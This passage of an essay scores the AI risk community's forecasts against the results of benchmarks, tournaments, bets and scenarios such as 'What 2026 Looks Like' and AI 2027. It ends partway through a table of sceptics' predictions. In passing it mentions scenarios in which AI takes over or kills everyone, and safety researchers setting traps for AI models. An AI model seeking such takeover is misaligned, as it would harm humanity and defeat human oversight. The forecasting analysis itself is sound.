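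Another participant, who had worked on the engineering for Davidson's model, said its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. Others pointed to superforecasters' low forecasts of training costs as evidence that the foundation had been unusually optimistic about AI's progress. None of this fully answers Yudkowsky, who wanted evidence that staff members' other opinions had controlled money or publicity, not just proof that they held them. The claim about spending is relevant, but it rests on one person's impression rather than a published count of grants.

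The documents partly support each side. Cotra wrote that her report did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to spread its main graphs widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that the foundation called the document informal. Yet Karnofsky recommended the method to the public and said it influenced his thinking about timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's judgement. Because he led the foundation, the report could have become its main forecast even though it was informal.

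Other members of the community used the report to reach different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but argued that Cotra's estimates of the compute required were far too high. One participant in the 2025 dispute recalled changing each number in her spreadsheet to a more plausible one and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, people were probably choosing numbers to fit their intuitions. The participant thought that working with the model had instead changed those intuitions.

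If we have to choose one forecast to represent the community in 2020, Cotra's forecast of 2050 is the best choice. It was public, it gave a specific year, and people at the centre of the community used it. The shorter timelines that staff discussed privately may well prove more accurate, but outsiders could not act on them. Supporters also cannot credit the community with Cotra's spending forecast while leaving out her date, because she used the spending forecast to calculate the date.

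## Forecasting tournaments and bets that have resolved

Cotra's report was largely one person's work, and nobody can yet score the main date it predicted. In forecasting tournaments, many people answer the same questions, which have a set closing date, and are paid for accuracy. These tournaments are the closest so far to the comparison Levermore wanted, in which people inside and outside the community forecast the same short-term events.

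### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, whose views on deep learning had informed Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, later became a professor of machine learning at Berkeley. In August 2021 his research group paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average forecaster stood to earn about $80 per benchmark.

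The hardest of the four was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. Computer science students got between 40 and 90 percent right, while the best AI model got about 7 percent. The researchers who built MATH warned that accuracy rose so slowly with model size that better algorithms would also be needed. Even Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic that year and was close to the leading believers in scaling, repeated the warning. In *Import AI 240*, an issue of his newsletter, he described MATH as an area where "just scaling things up doesn't help" (Clark, 2021).

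The second benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high school to professional level. The other two tested vision.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
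| CIFAR-10, robust version | classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

Google published the MATH result, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked a little too high. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following years. They expected 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, and AI made nearly four years of that expected progress in one year.

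The MATH paper was partly right about scaling. Minerva was a very large language model, but scale alone hadn't been enough. Google also trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of its many answers. These additional ideas arrived surprisingly quickly.

Steinhardt had thought even the contest's forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and he called the prediction of more than 50 percent by 2025 a big update for him. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about AI taking over AI research, also expected slower progress than the crowd on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

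These misses matter because Steinhardt and Lifland both took AI risk seriously. On the most surprising question in the contest, two of the AI risk community's better-informed members did worse than a crowd of paid forecasters, though two people can't represent the whole community. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He based this on impressions rather than recorded forecasts. For example, someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

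### Cotra and Piper ask who was surprised

In 2023 Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that language models had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023. They relied on Steinhardt's contest, AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, and what experts said afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for instance, had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and said the pace of progress had caught him completely off guard. Bengio told a Senate committee that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

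In their review, Cotra and Piper make a good case that experts underestimated language models. They don't show that the risk community did better, because they didn't compare the two groups. GPT models had surprised Cotra too. The review's best evidence of someone in the community forecasting better is Cotra's prediction of a billion-dollar training run by 2025, which was far closer than the tournament forecasts of training costs.

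Remarks made after the fact are also weaker evidence than forecasts. People who say they were surprised are easier to quote than people who weren't, and someone can be surprised by a product without having given it a low probability.

### Steinhardt tries again

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score reached 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score reached 86.4 percent, at the 66th percentile.

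He also checked his reasoning. He had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. He estimated that eight points came from training a model on worked solutions it had written itself, and most of the rest from GPT-4 being larger and better trained. He had anticipated most of these causes but forgotten that bigger models would usually also be trained on more data.

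Steinhardt then ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd first, followed by the AI experts in a large 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament, and Hypermind's forecasters. The tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he could not score it directly and instead compared its forecasts with more recent ones from Metaculus. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the experts'. If the tournament's forecasts had been good, each probability should have been about 5 percent.

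This reversed his impression from the year before that experts were even more conservative than hired forecasters. He explained that the earlier "forecasts" were mostly informal hallway remarks, while the experts in 2022 gave careful numbers with some money at stake. This matters for the wider dispute because much of the case against mainstream experts rests on their casual remarks about AI, not on probabilities they worked out.

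Metaculus's success doesn't mean that crowds always underestimate AI progress. In a 2023 study of AI questions on the site, Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred. Some forecasters also had inside information. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public and stayed out of that question. Anyone with similar access who did answer would have looked more skilled than they were.

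### The 2022 tournament

The tournament Steinhardt used was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. (Hadshar gives the two group sizes the other way round, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk.) Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind.

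The tournament does not directly test the claim about the risk community, because its experts were not mainstream researchers and not all of them were worried about AI. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), a recruitment call on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000. Its endorsers included William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI. Two analysts then judged applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements.

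About 42 percent of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the full report quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Going to a meetup doesn't make someone an AI risk thinker, and the 42 percent covers experts in every field. Attendance could be higher or lower among the roughly thirty AI experts who answered the questions about AI risk. Those AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

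According to a reader of the report, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who joined such an unusual project were more open than most to strange ideas, which might make them more willing to believe in large risks from AI.

### How the tournament's forecasts came out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (Forecasting Research Institute). Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The percentages below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The last column shows the first percentage divided by the second.

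| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The first three rows presumably give the probability of a score at least as high as the real one, since a benchmark score can take many values. A forecaster whose median was exactly right would then have given 50 percent. On that reading, the experts were nearly right about QuALITY, but their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were somewhat too low, and the superforecasters' were far too low.

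The four outcomes favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1 if we count them as one surprise. They are closely related, since all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, and three involve mathematics or exams. Multiplying the ratios as likelihood ratios, as if the outcomes were independent, gives about 65 to 1, which greatly overstates the evidence.

The experts did better on AI than the superforecasters. This is modestly encouraging for the risk community, because more of the experts were effective altruists and they gave higher estimates of AI risk. But the experts also worked on AI, so the result is equally good evidence that people who work on AI forecast it better than people who don't. Comparing these two groups can't separate the two explanations.

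Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The superforecasters' caution helped them on some questions about climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

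Expecting little change worked well in the tournament, except on AI, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Simple formulas that assumed no change or continued the existing trend were at least as accurate as individual participants. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a group's median can be accurate even when most of its members aren't.

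### Accuracy and worry

Forecasting Research Institute researchers also checked whether the tournament participants who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower probabilities of long-term catastrophe. They found essentially no correlation for any of the risks they examined, including AI.

Accuracy and concern about AI were almost uncorrelated, so neither supporters nor sceptics of the community can say that accurate forecasters tend to agree with them. But the measure of accuracy covers climate technology and weapons as well as AI. Worried people could have forecast AI better and hydrogen prices worse, leaving the overall correlation near zero.

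Another finding suggests that the difference on AI would have been small. The researchers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants who were most worried about AI and those who were least worried. People who give nearly the same short-term forecasts can't score very differently on them, however much they disagree about extinction. Epoch AI gave much the same explanation for why people with short and long timelines scored similarly.

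Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 could show a larger difference in accuracy between the groups. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Two leading members of the community had also given probabilities for the International Mathematical Olympiad question. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for an event on which their forecasts would differ. They chose whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 percent.

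In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. If we use the limits that Christiano and Yudkowsky gave as if they were exact forecasts, the scores are:

| Forecaster | Date | Probability | Log score | Likelihood ratio to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | −1.83 | 7.0 |
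| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 | 3.7 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | −2.53 | 3.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 | 1.0 |

Yudkowsky did best, and he and Christiano had the harder task because they made their forecasts before Google announced Minerva. The tournament stayed open for about four months after the announcement. Christiano still almost matched the tournament's experts.

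But the forecasts don't all concern exactly the same event. Christiano and Yudkowsky started from a published challenge that required an AI to write its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and its makers to release it publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that the release requirement could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed, and gave his probability for the ability alone. The 2025 models would have failed the challenge's strict terms, because they wrote their proofs in ordinary language and their makers had not released them. The tournament asked what year AI would win a gold medal, and the Forecasting Research Institute counted the July 2025 results.

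The outcome favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1 if the ability is what counts. If we apply the same two probabilities to the strict terms, it favours Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or 1.1 to 1. Counting ability is fairer because Yudkowsky endorsed that version.

Even then, 2 to 1 is weak evidence. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to understand AI better should now give Yudkowsky about a 67 percent chance of being the one who does. Christiano had said beforehand that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for winning, which is the same factor of two. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and a forecaster who had said 50 percent would have beaten Yudkowsky by 3 to 1.

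Events of this kind are also a slow way to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose 16 percent was exactly the right probability for each of a hundred similar, unrelated events. About 84 wouldn't happen, and each of those would favour Christiano slightly, by 1.1 to 1. The other 16 would each favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. On average, each event adds

0.16 · ln(0.16 / 0.08) + 0.84 · ln(0.84 / 0.92) ≈ 0.034

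to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour. To reach odds of 10 to 1, whose logarithm is about 2.3, we would need about 67 such events. The community and its critics have agreed on very few questions in advance, so it isn't surprising that their argument has lasted so long.

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano also can't show that the community forecasts better than mainstream experts, because both men belong to the community. It does show that members of the community disagreed by at least a factor of two about a specific event four years away. The ratio between Yudkowsky's probability and the superforecasters' is larger, 7 to 1, but it compares one person with the median of a group, and some superforecasters may have given probabilities as high as his.

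### Forecasts for 2025

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed is the best recent evidence about people who resemble today's risk community. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Most respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

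Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were good on most of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

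The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because many respondents probably knew about a recent result. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported score to 24 percent around the time of the survey, so anyone who answered after that had to predict a much smaller gain. The model also raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench, partly because they expected companies to train their models specifically for it. They underestimated progress on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made a model look dangerous.

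They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure misled some of them, but Epoch AI calculates that even a respondent who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2 percent when only about 0.6 percent did.

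Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the danger level it assigned to its models in three areas. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomous action, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. The main error was on weapons. Although most respondents were very worried about AI, they underestimated how soon models would give useful help to people without expert training.

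Two well-known forecasters from the AI risk community did very well, with Cotra coming third and Peter Wildeford fourteenth. But the survey had no separate group of mainstream experts answering the same questions, so it can't show that worried people forecast better than others. Epoch AI's main comparison divided respondents by their timelines. Respondents could also be compared by how worried they were, since about a quarter gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10 percent or less, although people who follow AI Digest aren't typical sceptics.

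Cotra has continued to make one-year forecasts, and some again underestimated the pace of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she scored ten of her predictions for 2026 five months early. She had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few weeks before writing, she decided she had been wrong, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

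### The expert panel and the missing test

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has collected monthly forecasts from a larger and more carefully chosen panel. It includes 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and AI policy specialists. The institute plans to continue until 2028.

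Experts on the panel expected faster progress than the public in 71 percent of comparisons. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected slower progress. Only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons among the four kinds of expert showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Employees of AI companies were therefore not noticeably more optimistic than economists, contrary to a common belief.

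In the panel's first surveys, 23 percent of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 6 percent of the public. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest set of problems saturated in September 2026. Most of the panel seems to have predicted this milestone years too late, though the score depends on the question's exact definition.

In another early result, the panel's experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress was the closest match to reality. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario happening. But a forecaster can expect 23 percent of a panel to choose a scenario and still be almost certain that another will get more votes. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

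The panel could be a better test than any tournament so far, because it includes people from organisations close to the risk community and many with no connection to it. The institute would need to record how worried each member was about AI risk before the questions resolved, then compare their scores on AI questions alone. It has instead published results grouped by profession.

No tournament has yet recruited the AI risk community and mainstream experts as opposing groups and scored both on AI progress. The closest was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which had 22 participants split between AI sceptics and AI-concerned experts. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent (Forecasting Research Institute). But the project's purpose was to find questions whose answers would change the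 participants' minds, and those questions resolve by 2030.

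## Detailed scenarios and forecasts that ran too fast

Each tournament question covers one outcome, but a few members of the AI risk community have published long accounts of the coming years, with prices, revenues and dates. The community's most admired predictions come from these accounts, as do some of its most premature ones.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and so on to 2026.

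The verdicts below draw mostly on two retrospectives. Jonny Spicer (2025) scored the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, and Collier (2026) went through the whole essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Year | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Met in November, with ChatGPT |
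| 2023 | Hype is intense, and revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Met; OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Unclear; the graders disagree |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Missed; it got worse |
| 2024 | Hype fades, and chatbots run short of new users | Missed |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Met, but the controls began in 2022 |
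| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Partly met, in 2022; the human players didn't know they faced an AI |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models work for longer | Met |
| 2025 | Safety researchers set traps for AI models and get confusing results | Met |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Met |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Met; Kokotajlo thinks the number is now in the billions |
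| 2026 | Companies train assistants largely on games | Missed; they used mathematics, coding and web research |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political territories | Missed, though the amount of propaganda is hard to measure |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk at length about their feelings and desires | Unclear; companies train them differently |

Spicer counted 35 predictions for the first three years and judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (His summary gives 8 and 6 for the last two categories, which would make the total 33.) The share he judged completely right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. He thought Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones, and the later years fit that pattern.

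These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who has written other forecasts with Kokotajlo. Spicer ranked the prediction that there would be no bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" but immediately lists exceptions.

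The essay is still remarkable because Kokotajlo foresaw that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, have the chatbots write notes to themselves before answering, and then build agents out of them. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He also owed part of his success to Cotra's report, which he drew on while assuming that computing would get cheaper and algorithms better about 50 percent faster than she expected.

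"What 2026 Looks Like" ends before the most controversial part of its story. Kokotajlo later explained that his median for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI much later had found the story plausible without noticing that it was heading towards an AI takeover. Its accuracy up to 2026 is some evidence for his model of AI progress, but whether AI takes over also depends on how AI systems behave once they are powerful enough to do so.

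A scenario also has to be graded differently from a forecast. If a writer makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, about 28 should come true, but the chance that all of them do is only 0.04 percent, so a few misses prove little. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to his claims, so we can't calculate a log score. He invited anyone who held the errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario from 2021. The challenge is fair, and without such a scenario we can't tell how far he beat other well-informed people.

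### Situational Awareness

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion in AI investment for 2026. According to the figures Matthews cites, companies are spending 25 to 35 percent more than that.

Aschenbrenner based his forecast of AGI on what he called counting orders of magnitude. He expected both physical compute and the efficiency of algorithms to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together that makes

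10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

so effective compute would grow tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. This is close to the 10.7 times a year that Alexander used when he reassessed Cotra's forecast. Aschenbrenner then added the gains from giving models tools and more time to think. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high school student, and argued that another jump of that size would produce something able to do an AI researcher's job.

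Aschenbrenner's last step, from compute to a date for AGI, is much weaker than his arithmetic. AI capability has no agreed scale, so he could be right about compute and still be wrong about the date. He also called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. People often report this as a flat prediction, but even that prediction hasn't failed yet.

Two reviews of Aschenbrenner's other predictions suggest that he understood engineering and money better than politics. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that eight concrete predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true by May 2026, including the shift to models that reason for longer before answering and electricity becoming a tighter limit than chips. Eight others had failed, including a voluntary merger of AI laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, and a coalition of democracies.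 A month later, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) counted three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that freely downloadable models would fade. The totals differ because each grader chose which claims to count.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional American company automates coding in early 2027, uses AI to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. AI then kills everyone in one of the two endings.

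The title misled many people about what the authors expected. According to AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Lifland, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, his median was 2028 and other authors' medians were later. Lifland has explained that for most of them, the single most likely year was 2027 or 2028.

Scenarios can also run early because of how people write them. Suppose a project has five steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking four months and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. A writer who always picks the likelier duration will have the project finish in 20 months. But the chance that every step goes that quickly is only 8 percent, and the median for the whole project is 32 months.

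In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 scenario with what had happened and concluded that actual progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*).

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
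| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The authors also thought AI was speeding up software research less than they had expected, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote.

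The scenario puts the passage from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or roughly the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. In July 2026 they added a note to their post saying that newer data put the pace at "more like 75%". Dividing the original months by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

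The forecasters deserve credit for giving themselves an unflattering grade, but they also chose how to calculate it. When they averaged 15 individual predictions instead of grouping them by subject, they got 75 percent, with a median of 84 percent. They preferred the lower, grouped figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. On METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph they had published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw the faster graph.

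Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, such as agents that impressed in demonstrations but often bungled real tasks. Some were easy to predict, and its authors admit that one was already true at publication. A LessWrong participant who tracks 53 of the scenario's claims finds that progress has been slower than predicted on several measures of capability and compute, but that worries about hacking and laboratory security have arrived earlier.

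### The trouble with the model

AI 2027 supported its dates with a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than people. A computational physicist reviewed the code in 2025 and criticized both its structure and its numbers.

His main target was a curve to which the authors gave about 40 percent of the weight. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

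4.5 · (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, this approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, however low it starts. Someone tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The physicist accepted that progress might accelerate, but thought the authors had given little evidence for this particular curve. They had also treated the 10 percent as certain, although it strongly affects the result. One of their arguments was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training, but he pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, so it counted against them.

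Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted part of it. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and his revised model allowed for uncertainty in the 10 percent. He still disagreed about the method more generally. A year later, though, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon full automation of coding requires or how sharply the trend will bend upwards. They now preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

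The flaws matter because the simulation made the dates look better supported than they were. The flaws don't show that the dates were wrong, since the authors also relied on their own judgement.

### Later, then sooner

In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo's team had revised its forecast and now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029.

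The forecasts soon moved back to earlier dates. By April his median was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

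Their main reason was a report on Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

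The scenario was too fast about 2025, but it may have been too slow about 2026 on the measure that matters most for its plot. The new evidence is thin, however. METR said the new rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period could also have been unusually slow.

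If METR is right, the August forecast did badly. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, for a log score below −3.2. Others in the community made the same mistake. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

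### Anthropic's country of geniuses

Some of the earliest dates come from Anthropic. In 2024 its CEO, Dario Amodei, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It said they would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for days or weeks. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists this as a prediction of "AGI by early 2027" and contrasts such dates with those of Metaculus forecasters, who gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033.

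The deadline is only months away, and Anthropic does not appear to have such a system. METR found that Anthropic's staff still use AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. The forecast now looks likely to miss, though perhaps not by many years.

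Amodei has already missed a shorter deadline. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. When that period ended, he applied the claim to Anthropic's own code rather than all code. Kokotajlo, who is not a sceptic, told Collier that Amodei had been "too bullish" about when AGI would arrive. Anthropic raises money on the promise of powerful AI, which is a reason to discount its dates more heavily than an independent forecaster's.

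### The sceptics' dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised deep learning, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. He and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who disputed Sutton's lesson, have also published dated forecasts. Brooks published his on 1 January 2018, and Marcus's forecasts below are from a list published on 1 January 2025.

| Forecaster | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
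| Brooks | No driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2021 | Met; San Francisco got one in 2022 |
| Brooks | The popular press starts saying by 2020 that the era of deep learning is over | Met in its wording, but deep learning was about to take off |
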